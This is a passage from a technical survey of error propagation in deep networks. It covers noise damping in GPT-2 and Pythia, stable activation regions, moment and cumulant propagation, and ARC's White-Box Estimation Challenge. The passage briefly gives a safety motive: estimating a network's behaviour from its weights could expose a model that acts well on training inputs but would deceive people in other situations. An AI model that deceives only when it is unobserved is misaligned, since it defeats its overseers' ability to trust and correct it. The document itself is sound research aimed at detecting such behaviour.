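This sum grows only logarithmically with depth. Going from 10 layers to 100 raises the total error by a third, but if every layer had the same relative error, it would multiply the total by 3.2.

Tarawneh tested how scaling affects noise tolerance in small residual MLPs. He added noise to every weight matrix and activation, in proportion to its size, and measured how much noise it took to bring accuracy halfway down to chance. One design multiplied every block's output by 1/√8, and the tolerated noise fell from 38% with 8 layers to 20% with 64. The other used a factor of 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, and the tolerated noise rose slightly over the same range, from 38% to 41%. The two designs are identical at 8 layers and both have residual connections, so the scaling must account for the difference.

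He then tested published language models, this time looking for the noise level that halves their accuracy at predicting the next token. "Amplification" in the table is the change in predicted probabilities per unit of noise.

| Model | Layers | Width | Tolerated noise | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 14.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 20.5% | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 26.1% | 3.9 |
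| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 30.1% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 21.8% | 5.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 12.6% | 29.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.2% | 7.5 |

In the GPT-2 family, a model with four times as many layers tolerated twice as much noise, even though the deeper models received noise in more places. This is evidence against the view that errors always grow with depth. But the deeper models are also wider, and the Pythia models don't show the same pattern. Pythia-410M has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 Medium, yet its amplification is five times as high. The particular weights a model learns evidently matter at least as much as the number of layers.

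Jaca and colleagues computed the slopes of the separate parts of a transformer. Attention and MLP blocks enlarged small disturbances, while normalization and the residual connections counteracted this growth.

### Recovery from noise and removed weights

Arora and colleagues described in 2018 how noise fades as it passes through trained image classifiers. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, ran a similar experiment on language models to find out how well a model recovers from pruning, which sets many of its weights to zero. To separate errors carried over from earlier layers from newly added ones, they added random noise to the output of a single layer and left all the others intact. The noise was 1% of the activation's size, roughly the error that pruning causes.

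In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the relative error grew when the noise entered at an early layer. It usually shrank steadily when the noise entered at a middle or late layer, and the activation vector turned back toward its original direction. Other models broadly followed the same pattern, though layers a few positions apart could differ a lot. When all layers are pruned at once, the total error still grows with depth, because each layer adds a new error before later layers have damped the earlier ones.

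The researchers used these measurements to decide which layers to prune most. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.1 to 30.6 when one existing method removed 70% of the weights from LLaMA-2-7B. Shifting some of the pruning to layers whose errors fade lowered it to 23.2, while shifting it at random raised it to 36.7. The differences in damping are therefore useful for pruning, but the pruned model still predicts text much worse than the original.

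With noise of only 0.01%, the relative error instead grew from every layer tested. Jing and colleagues conclude that damping comes from the nonlinear parts of the network, which small disturbances don't engage. If so, errors would grow while they are small, shrink once they are large, and settle somewhere in between. But rounding alone could make such a small error appear to grow. The experiments use 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number to about one part in 2,000, so a disturbance of 0.01% is smaller than the rounding errors. Jing and colleagues rule out numerical artifacts because the change between the two behaviors is gradual, but the effect of rounding would also fade gradually as the noise gets larger. In Tarawneh's tests of GPT-2, the amplification was practically the same at 0.2% and 1% noise, which suggests that 1% was still too little to engage the nonlinear parts of those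 models.

### Flat regions around activations

Larger changes have strongly nonlinear effects. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps from one prompt's activations after the first layer to another's. The model's output stayed nearly constant for much of the way and then changed abruptly. Models with random weights had no such stable regions. The regions appeared during training, and their boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

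Hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the path from one prompt to the other, but the path usually crossed only one boundary between regions. Guaranteed bounds are so pessimistic partly because a bounding method has to allow for each switch separately, even though most of the switches together make little difference to the output.

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the flat regions in GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the regions a little flatter and their boundaries steeper. When the researchers held the outputs of the MLP blocks constant along the path, the flat regions disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant changed little. A version of the model without normalization behaved almost the same, so normalization can't be the only cause of damping.

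Near the steep boundaries, however, the MLP blocks are unusually sensitive, and a small error can move the activation into a different region. An approximation can therefore be harmless on most inputs but badly wrong on the few that lie close to a boundary.

### Damping and forgetting

The main difficulty with this view is that if a network shrank every difference, as in the ordered regime, it would also erase the differences between its inputs and be useless. A useful network can only damp differences that the rest of its computation doesn't need.

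*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* makes this trade-off measurable in recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. In the simplest of them, each memory entry changes at every token according to

h(next) = a·h + u

The forgetting factor a lies between 0 and 1, and u is the new information. Let a_max be the largest forgetting factor the allowed inputs can produce, and d the uncertainty that each new token adds. The half-width of the interval for h then follows the error recursion with a gain of a_max, and levels off at d/(1 − a_max). This is the limit ε/γ with d as ε and 1 − a_max as the mixing rate γ, and here it is a worst-case guarantee.

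The paper extends this to several layers, for a passage that repeats endlessly before the text of interest and may be disturbed differently in each copy. If each memory entry loses some of its content over one passage, the output converges, and the interval computed from these limits contains it. A second theorem gives one wider interval that covers any number of repetitions, including none. Neither calculation takes longer when the context is longer.

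The experiments used two-layer models that classify film reviews, with up to 4,096 tokens of neutral text placed before the review. Between 256 and 4,096 tokens, the ratio of the computed sensitivity to the true one changed by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06. The ratio was between about 500 and 178,000, so the bounds leveled off but were very loose. The bounds were much worse for a model whose memory entries rotate. Although its memory also fades, wrapping enlarged the boxes at every step, and from 1,024 tokens on, the bounds for almost every review exceeded the largest number the computer could store. Enclosing the entries in disks instead of boxes solved this, because a disk doesn't grow when it turns.

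Training for tight bounds showed that damping can also make a model forget. In one type of model, a cap limited the memory's time constant to 512 tokens. The model classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly, and the bounds guaranteed a correct answer for 72.2% with any number of repetitions. But when 4,096 neutral words followed a review, no detectable trace of it remained. On a task that required memory, only a cap of twice the necessary span preserved both the guarantees and most of the memory. This forgetting happens across tokens rather than layers, but a deep network also has to preserve early differences that later layers need.

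Experiments with corrupted input text suggest that language models satisfy this constraint. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typing errors and similar corruptions to math problems and compared the activations with those for the clean text. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity, which is roughly proportional to the squared relative error. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, between 21% and 60% of the initial difference disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, almost none of it did, except when the corruption replaced words with homophones. The difference built up more across the layers in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the average difference in the last third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.1 times for the model with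 14 billion.

A typing error changes the text, however, so it may be useful for a model to represent it. More damping also didn't mean better answers. On three further kinds of typing error, the final difference was four to five times as large in Llama 3 8B as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without the errors, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60% to 72% of its own.

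A disturbance that seems to fade at one token position may also have spread to others. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a vector representing a concept to the activations of one sentence in Llama 3.1 8B. In later layers, the activations turned back toward their original direction, and the part of the difference that pointed along the added vector shrank. But when the prompt asked which of ten sentences contained the vector, the model's answer was correct up to 88% of the time. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer right after the vector was added shifted their attention most strongly to the affected sentence. Attention had thus passed information about the disturbance to other positions before it faded at the original one.

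The same is true of plain noise if it is strong enough. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), every model tested could identify which of two sentences had noisy activations at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Below a certain strength, the noise had no effect on the answers. Measuring one direction at one position can therefore overstate how much of an error the network removes.

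### Random noise and reconstruction errors

Most of the evidence for damping comes from tests with random noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so little of it falls along the directions that later layers read. The errors of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder aren't random, so the evidence applies to them only if they also lie mostly outside those directions.

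Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared a model's sensitivity to changes in different directions. Some directions represented concepts, such as the average difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home" across many similar pairs, and others were random. They turned an activation in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B toward one direction, or toward a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which a late layer changed by a set amount. They described the results with an exponent p. At p = 2, a mixture has the same effect as a single direction, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. A higher p means the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect.

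The average p was 2.42 for concept directions, 2.28 for the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, and 2.03 for random directions. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other language models. This fits the theory that a network storing many features in overlapping directions has to suppress small mixtures of them while letting single features through. The researchers note that later layers may instead be pushing unusual activations back toward the normal range.

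The network is only modestly more sensitive to errors along single features than to mixtures. With p = 2.4, an error split evenly between two equally sensitive directions has to be about 6% larger than an error along one of them to have the same effect. If the formula also holds for mixtures of a thousand features, an error spread evenly over them could be 1.8 times as large as a single-feature error with the same effect. The true factor may be higher, because the directions tested only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which would raise the factor to between three and four.

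An autoencoder's error is likely to contain parts of real features, since it arises when the autoencoder misses a feature or gets its strength wrong. Some of the error would then lie in the sensitive directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a direct test in which Gurnee replaced an early activation with its reconstruction. The model's predictions changed more than when he used a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim later compared reconstruction errors with disturbances more realistic than random noise, and found that the errors were not unusually harmful. Even so, a test with random noise will make a model look more tolerant of reconstruction errors than it is.

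## The view that depth can be paid for: carrying more statistics

An analyst can't control damping, which depends on the network, but can choose how many statistics to carry between layers. The third view concerns this choice. In the error recursion, the total error after any fixed number of layers is proportional to d, the error that each layer adds. If carrying more statistics makes d small enough, the total can be as small as the analyst wants, even with a gain above 1, though this takes more computation.

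Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have developed this view furthest. They want to estimate a network's average behavior from its weights, without running it on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, good estimates could expose a model that behaves well on every training input but would deceive people in other situations.

### Moment propagation

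Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry, and the other positions hold the covariances between pairs. For an affine layer y = Wx + b:

mean of y = Wμ + b

covariance of y = WΣWᵀ

Both formulas are exact for any distribution, and if x is Gaussian, then y is too.

The ReLU step needs the Gaussian assumption. For a neuron whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has

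mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point, so Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that the neuron is on. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean.

In a network with one hidden layer, the input to every ReLU is Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) uses this to derive the exact mean and variance of a trained network's output. The input to a second hidden layer is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, which is not Gaussian, but the method applies the same formulas as if it were, so its results are approximate from that layer on.

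### Where the error enters

Two neurons in a row are enough to show the problem. Suppose the input z is standard normal, the first neuron computes x = ReLU(z), and the second computes ReLU(x − 0.5).

The formulas give x an exact mean of 0.399, mean square of 0.5 and variance of 0.341. The method then treats x as a Gaussian with this mean and variance. Subtracting 0.5 leaves a mean of −0.101 and a standard deviation of 0.584, for which the ReLU formula gives an output mean of 0.186. The second neuron is on only when z exceeds 0.5, and its output is then z − 0.5, so the true mean is 0.198 and the estimate is about 6% low.

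The error comes from the refit, which keeps the mean and variance of x but changes the shape of its distribution. The true x is zero half of the time and otherwise follows the right half of a bell curve. The fitted Gaussian gives negative values a probability of 25%, although a ReLU never outputs them. It also puts x above 0.5 in 43% of cases instead of 31%, but the average excess in those cases is 0.43 instead of 0.64. These two mistakes nearly cancel, so the resulting mean is only 6% off.

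The errors cancel far less in the tail. If the second neuron subtracts 2 instead of 0.5, its true mean output is 0.0085, but the refit gives 0.00054, about 16 times too small.

Wide layers make the refit more accurate because each neuron sums many outputs from the previous layer. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian. If n terms are independent and similar in size, the skewness of their sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

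### Assumed density filtering

Gaussian assumed density filtering is derived differently from Gaussian moment propagation, but for a neural network the two are the same calculation. This is because the Gaussian closest to a distribution in KL divergence has the same mean and covariance as that distribution.

Frey and Hinton worked out the ReLU formulas in 1999 for a type of probabilistic network. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) applied them to image networks so that a single pass gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The only new parameter is the amount of noise in the input.

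To keep the pass cheap, Gast and Roth treat all neurons in a layer as independent. Each neuron carries a mean and a variance, and an affine layer multiplies the variances by the squares of its weights. They describe the procedure as greedy: each refit is the best one for its own layer, given the refits before it, but the whole sequence need not be the best possible. (Readers who look up the formulas should know that the paper prints μ where μ² belongs in the mean square.)

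*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used the method to find the pixels that matter most for a classification. It kept some pixels fixed, treated the rest as random noise, and computed how much the output was expected to change. One version treated neurons as independent, and another kept a compressed form of the covariances. The two gave similar results on handwritten digits, but on photographs, with a much deeper network, the version with covariances picked out finer details, such as parts of a dog's face.

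### What dropping correlations costs

Treating neurons as independent can give the wrong variance even in a linear network. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which m neurons all copy the same standard normal input and an output neuron averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. A method that assumes independence gives 1/m, because averaging independent values cancels most of their variation. With 256 neurons, the computed standard deviation is 16 times too small.

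The method can also overestimate the variance. If a neuron subtracts one copy of an input with variance 1 from another, the result is always zero, but the method gives it a variance of 2. Interval bounds lose the same kind of information, although their errors always make the region larger.

Dropping correlations can even disable a method. Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, used neural networks to track a changing system from noisy measurements. Each measurement should shift the estimate of the system's state by an amount that depends on the covariance between the measurement and the state. If the calculation sets this covariance to zero, the measurements have no effect on the estimate.

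With full covariances, the same approach worked on a difficult case, the Lorenz system, which is a chaotic model of air currents. The filter received measurements of only one of the system's three variables, about one full orbit apart. Its typical error was 15.2 before each new measurement and 9.8 after. A filter that approximates the network with a straight line at each step had a typical error of 21 before and 71 after, so new data made its estimate much worse.

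Carrying full covariances through a layer of width n requires multiplying n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, whereas running one input through the layer takes about n². One pass with covariances therefore takes as much computation as sampling a number of inputs proportional to n. This can still be worthwhile in small networks. *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (Look, Kandemir and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on eight standard prediction tasks, using networks with uncertain weights. On seven of the tasks, propagating moments did about as well as drawing 128 random samples, and took about as much computation as drawing 12.

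### Accuracy with full covariances

For a long time, the obstacle was the covariance between two ReLU outputs, for which researchers had only rough approximations. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, found a general formula. If two Gaussian inputs have correlation ρ, and m₁ and m₂ are the mean outputs of the two neurons, the covariance of the outputs is the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of

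(ρᵏ/k!) · (σ₁ᵏ × k-th derivative of m₁) · (σ₂ᵏ × k-th derivative of m₂)

where the derivatives are with respect to each neuron's input mean. For ReLU, the first term is simply the input covariance times the probability that the first neuron is on times the probability that the second is on. In a test with ρ = 0.5 and unit variances, the first term alone was never off by more than 0.020, and four terms were never off by more than 0.0004. Kuang and Lin later replaced the series with closed formulas for ReLU and several other functions, and extended them to residual layers. They don't have a formula for softmax, which attention uses, so the method can't yet handle a whole transformer.

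Wright and colleagues tested how accuracy changes with depth. They built random ReLU networks, computed the variance of the output, and compared it with the variance over 75,000 sampled inputs. The table shows how much the sampled variance exceeded the computed variance, averaged over 200 trials.

| Network | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 neurons per layer | 1.0% | 1.6% |
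| Convolutional, 10 channels | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Doubling the depth increased the error but less than doubled it. The estimated means were off by 0.1% or less on average. In a trained digit classifier with six layers, the variance errors for the ten outputs ranged from 0.1% to 0.9%, while an older method that first approximates the network was off by 38% to 73%. The results are encouraging, but two depths are too few to establish a trend.

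A theorem by Kuang and Lin covers networks with any number of layers whose inputs have a small spread s. With exact mean and covariance formulas, the distance between the true and the computed distribution is of order s⁴ at every layer. Replacing the network with a linear approximation generally gives an error of order s². Halving the spread divides the first error by 16 and the second by 4.

Depth changes the constant in front but not the exponent. At each layer, the proof multiplies the inherited error by a factor that depends on the weights, so a version of the gain remains. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

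When the spread is not small, exact covariances guarantee very little. In another of Kuang and Lin's examples, a neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron switches on only if it receives more than 3, which never happens. But the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it assigns a 2.3% probability to values above 3. With a large enough next weight, this small false probability can cause an error of any size. Removing the error requires information beyond the covariance.

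Kuang and Lin also warn against judging these methods by how well a network performs after training with them. If a formula computes the wrong variance in a consistent way, training can find weights for which the wrong formula happens to give the right answer. Comparing the methods with sampling on a fixed network is therefore more reliable.

### Cumulant propagation

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced cumulant propagation, which does not have this limit. The method tracks all cumulants up to an order K that the analyst chooses, not just means and covariances. The original version was for arithmetic circuits, and Wu and colleagues adapted it to wide neural networks.

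A cumulant is the part of an average product that lower-order cumulants don't account for. The average of XY, for example, is the product of the two means plus the covariance, so the covariance is the second-order cumulant. The average of XYZ is the product of the three means, plus three terms that each multiply a mean by a covariance, plus a remainder, which is the third-order cumulant. For a single variable, the third-order cumulant is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. All of a Gaussian's cumulants from the third order up are zero.

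Affine layers are easy to handle. A covariance matrix Σ has two indices, and the layer updates it to WΣWᵀ, multiplying by W once for each index. Third-order cumulants form an array of n³ numbers with three indices, so the layer multiplies it by W three times. In general, updating the cumulants of order k takes about nᵏ⁺¹ operations.

For the nonlinear function f, the method uses a Hermite expansion. If the neuron's input has mean μ and variance σ², this is the series

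f(z) = c₀ + c₁(z − μ) + (c₂/2)[(z − μ)² − σ²] + …

It resembles a Taylor series, but each coefficient cₖ is the average k-th derivative of f under the Gaussian with that mean and variance, not the derivative at a single point. The difference matters for ReLU, which has a kink at zero and is straight everywhere else, so its derivatives at one point give little information about its overall shape. For ReLU, c₀ is the mean output from the formula above and c₁ is the probability that the neuron is on. Cutting the series off at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest average squared error under the Gaussian.

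To find a cumulant of several neurons' outputs, Wu and colleagues add up contributions, each drawn as a diagram. In each diagram, a neuron has some number of points, and a neuron with k points contributes the factor cₖ/k!. They then split the points into groups, and each group represents one cumulant of the neurons' inputs. For instance, a group with one point from neuron 1 and two from neuron 2 represents a third-order cumulant that involves neuron 2 twice. A diagram's contribution is the product of the neurons' factors and the groups' cumulants.

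A diagram counts only if it meets two conditions. Its groups must link all the neurons together, because a cumulant measures only what the neurons have in common. And no group of one or two points may lie inside a single neuron, because the Hermite coefficients already include each neuron's mean and variance.

The two-neuron example needs only the simplest diagrams, which have a single output neuron. The diagram with no points gives c₀, the Gaussian estimate of 0.186. The first correction comes from the diagram with one group of three points. It equals c₃/6 times the third cumulant of x, which is 0.326, and it raises the estimate by 0.011 to 0.197. Carrying this extra statistic reduces the error from 6% to 0.5%.

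The next term, from the fourth cumulant, contributes −0.022, which by itself would make the estimate much worse. The diagram with two groups of three points contributes +0.024, and with both terms the estimate is 0.199, or 0.4% too high. For an average of n independent variables, rescaled to a fixed variance, these two contributions shrink at the same rate as n grows, so a method should keep both or neither. The later terms need not be small with a single neuron per layer, but they shrink quickly in a wide layer.

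A fitted Gaussian is always a real distribution, but cumulant propagation can produce cumulants that no distribution has. This happens whenever the method carries nonzero third-order cumulants and sets all higher ones to zero, because only Gaussians have finitely many nonzero cumulants. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* points out, the estimated average of a square can then be negative, and the estimated probability that a logical circuit outputs 1 can be below 0 or above 1.

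### A neuron's own variance

Early versions of the method failed in wide networks because of the covariance formula of Wright and colleagues. Two different neurons in a wide random network have a covariance of about 1/√n. The formula's second term contains the square of this, about 1/n, so dropping that term does little harm. But the formula also gives the variance of a single neuron, which is its covariance with itself. In that case the correlation is 1, and the terms don't get smaller as the network gets wider.

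For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the first term gives a variance of 0.25. The true value is 0.341, so the estimate is 27% low at any width. The same problem affects every higher cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

Wu and colleagues solve this by expanding both the activation function and its powers. To get a neuron's variance, they compute the average of f² directly and subtract the square of the mean, which is exact for a Gaussian input. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. With K = 1, for example, they track each neuron's mean and one average variance for the whole layer.

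For K = 2 and a ReLU network without bias terms, the whole method is short:

```
μ ← 0,  Σ ← identity matrix
for each weight matrix W:
    μ ← Wμ
    Σ ← WΣWᵀ
    if a ReLU follows:
        for each neuron i:
            σᵢ ← √Σᵢᵢ
            pᵢ ← Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ)
            mᵢ ← μᵢpᵢ + σᵢφ(μᵢ/σᵢ)
            sᵢ ← (μᵢ² + σᵢ²)pᵢ + μᵢσᵢφ(μᵢ/σᵢ)
        for each pair i ≠ j:
            Σᵢⱼ ← pᵢpⱼΣᵢⱼ
        for each neuron i:
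            Σᵢᵢ ← sᵢ − mᵢ²
            μᵢ ← mᵢ
return μ
```

The covariances between different neurons include only the first term of the formula, while the variances are exact for Gaussian inputs. In wide random networks, Kuang and Lin's exact covariances would hardly improve the result.

When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment, the mean squared error stopped falling as they made the networks wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. Macdonald and colleagues take the same shortcut in their compressed covariances, where they also use pᵢ²Σᵢᵢ for the variances. Their networks were trained, so the loss of accuracy may be different.

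### What each order costs and gains

In experiments with random ReLU networks, Wu and colleagues found that the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ once the network is wide enough, so each additional order divides the error by about n. The table compares the number of arithmetic operations that this method and random sampling need for L hidden layers, counting only the leading terms.

| K | Mean squared error | Basic method | Factorized method | Sampling to the same error |
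|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/n | 4n²L | same | proportional to n³L |
| 2 | about 1/n² | 7n³L | same | proportional to n⁴L |
| 3 | about 1/n³ | 2.3n⁴L | 30n³L² | proportional to n⁵L |
| 4 | about 1/n⁴ | 1.25n⁵L | 24n⁴L² | proportional to n⁶L |

The factorized method gives the same answer as the basic one. It stores about n² numbers, from which all n³ third-order cumulants can be rebuilt after every step of the calculation. This reduces the computation by a factor of n, but the computation then grows with the square of the depth.

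Two theorems guarantee how quickly each method reaches a target mean squared error ε². The first shows that the basic method reaches any target in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling. This is slower than the table suggests because K must be a whole number. If the target is slightly smaller than 1/n², the method needs K = 3 and does almost n times more work than it would for 1/n². The second theorem shows that the factorized method takes time proportional to n/ε² when the target is about 1/n² or smaller, which is n times faster than sampling.

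These are strong results, but they rest on several assumptions:

- The weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, and the inputs are also Gaussian.
- The depth stays fixed while the width grows. The constants may depend on the depth in any way.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to other functions.
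- The target error shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The error is an average over random draws of the weights.

So "any wanted error" means any error of this kind, in a network that is wide enough. For a network of fixed width, nobody has proved that raising K keeps reducing the error, and in the experiments with narrow networks, raising K sometimes increased it.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with a width of 256, running each on 17 billion random inputs to find the true means. In networks with two hidden layers, the factorized method's mean squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and the advantage shrank further in deeper networks. Spreading the samples more evenly, a common improvement on random sampling, reduced the sampling error by at most about a factor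 of ten. Results were similar for GELU and tanh, two other common activation functions.

Counting operations favors the method somewhat. Its advantage in running time was smaller, and clear only with two hidden layers, because a small share of the operations, which nobody has optimized, takes up most of the running time.

### Rare events

The refit in the two-neuron example was 6% off in the middle of the distribution and 16 times too small in the tail. Extra statistics should therefore help most with rare events, which are also the hardest to estimate by sampling. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N random runs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np). When p is below 1/N, this error is more than 100%, so guessing zero is more accurate.

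Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks with a width of 256. They replaced the last of four ReLU layers with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They ran the factorized method with K = 3 and compared it with 5,695 random runs, which take a similar number of operations.

With that many runs, sampling is useless for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000. Sampling has a relative error of roughly 1,000% for those events and would need about 1,100 times as many runs to reach 30%.

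Two other baselines use sampling to estimate statistics of the last layer's input and then extrapolate to the tail. One fits a Gaussian to the mean and variance, and the other also uses the third cumulant. The second did better, so the third cumulant carries useful information about the tail. Cumulant propagation did better still, because it computed that cumulant more accurately than sampling could. It stayed ahead of all the baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For even rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero.

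### Trained networks

ARC is interested in rare events because of safety. If a harmful action is rare enough, ordinary training may never encounter it, but training on a computed probability of the action could still make it less likely. However, the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and trained weights are far from random.

Wu and colleagues tried such training on a small scale, using the K = 2 method to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples. One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that the errors from random samples differ from step to step and tend to cancel over many steps, while the consistent bias of a computed estimate does not cancel.

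Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Covariance propagation handled the digit classifier of Wright and colleagues without difficulty. In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022), Fischer and colleagues found that networks trained on handwritten digits classify them largely by transforming means and covariances from layer to layer. They also built a dataset whose classes differ only in correlations of third and higher order. On this dataset, any method that carries only means and covariances would compute the same output for every class, however well the network distinguishes them.

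In a trained network, then, the important statistics may be a few particular cumulants of high order. Tracking all cumulants of that order would take far too much computation, since their number grows as nᴷ. ARC proposes to give the method "advice" about which ones to track, and to update that advice after every training step. The advice could be a compressed description of the weights that separates the structure training has created from the part that still looks random. ARC doesn't expect this to work exactly as stated, because a network could begin by computing a scrambled function of its own weights. The analyst would then need a short description of the scrambled result, which a description of the weights doesn't provide.

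## Does width make up for depth?

The theorems on cumulant propagation fix the depth and let the width grow, so they don't show how much extra width a deeper network needs. Wu and colleagues have a conjecture about this. They divide the mean squared error by the variance of a single run, which measures how much a neuron's output varies from one random input to the next. In these units, sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, they conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order K gives an error of at most

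c · (L/n)ᴷ

where c depends only on K. If this is right, a network that is both twice as deep and twice as wide has the same limit on its error.

### How the error grows with depth

The conjecture comes from a heuristic analysis. Wu and colleagues tested it on ReLU networks of width 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and the error grew roughly as Lᴷ in the deeper networks.

With K = 3, the squared error grows as L³, so the size of the error grows as L^1.5. Equal one-step errors of size d can't produce this growth when the gain is 1, because they add up to at most L·d. Either the gain is above 1 or each layer's fresh error is larger than the last. The second is plausible because the fresh errors come from the cumulants that the method drops, and those cumulants also build up with depth.

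Sampling doesn't have this problem because every run passes exact activations from layer to layer. Extra layers increase the compute per run but not the normalized error. Cumulant propagation therefore loses its advantage over sampling as networks get deeper. At width 256, the advantage was large with two hidden layers and smaller with four, and with eight the K = 4 version was less accurate than sampling. According to the theorems, it would outperform sampling again in a wide enough network.

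### Averages over weights and averages over inputs

The ratio L/n also appears in an older theory of random networks. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network are exactly Gaussian. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2022) and Hanin's later work on cumulants describe how the outputs of finite-width networks deviate from a Gaussian. Each layer adds a deviation of order 1/n, so the total over L layers is of order L/n.

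That theory can't replace an estimate for one network, because it fixes the input and averages over random weights, while an estimator takes fixed weights and averages over inputs. Reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights turns its pre-ReLU input z into −z, and random weights are equally likely to have either set of signs, so the mean and third cumulant of z are zero when averaged over weights. In a particular network they usually aren't zero, and the K = 3 method computes both. Wu and colleagues do average over weights, but only after comparing each network's estimate with its true mean.

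### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition on this problem. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that its own methods break down as depth grows and that it was very confident others could improve them. The competition allowed any method, including sampling and AI-written code, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

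Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean activation of every neuron. AIcrowd compares the estimates for the last layer with averages over a very large number of random runs and counts the program's arithmetic operations. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the operation budget used, with a minimum share of 10%, and lower scores are better. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

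After a warm-up with eight layers, the contest had two phases with different networks.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| L/n | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget in operations | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Random runs within the budget | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling, and that the organizers made the change so that cumulant propagation would be more competitive. They still expected 16 layers to be difficult for it.

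Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, according to a contestant's forum post. The results below come from the public leaderboard and from contestants' own write-ups, most of them under usernames. They don't show who won, because the final ranking depends on a separate run on networks that the contestants have not seen.

### Thirty-two layers: sampling wins

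Plain random sampling scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better from choosing the inputs deliberately. The networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. A program can therefore account for an input's length exactly and only has to average over directions.

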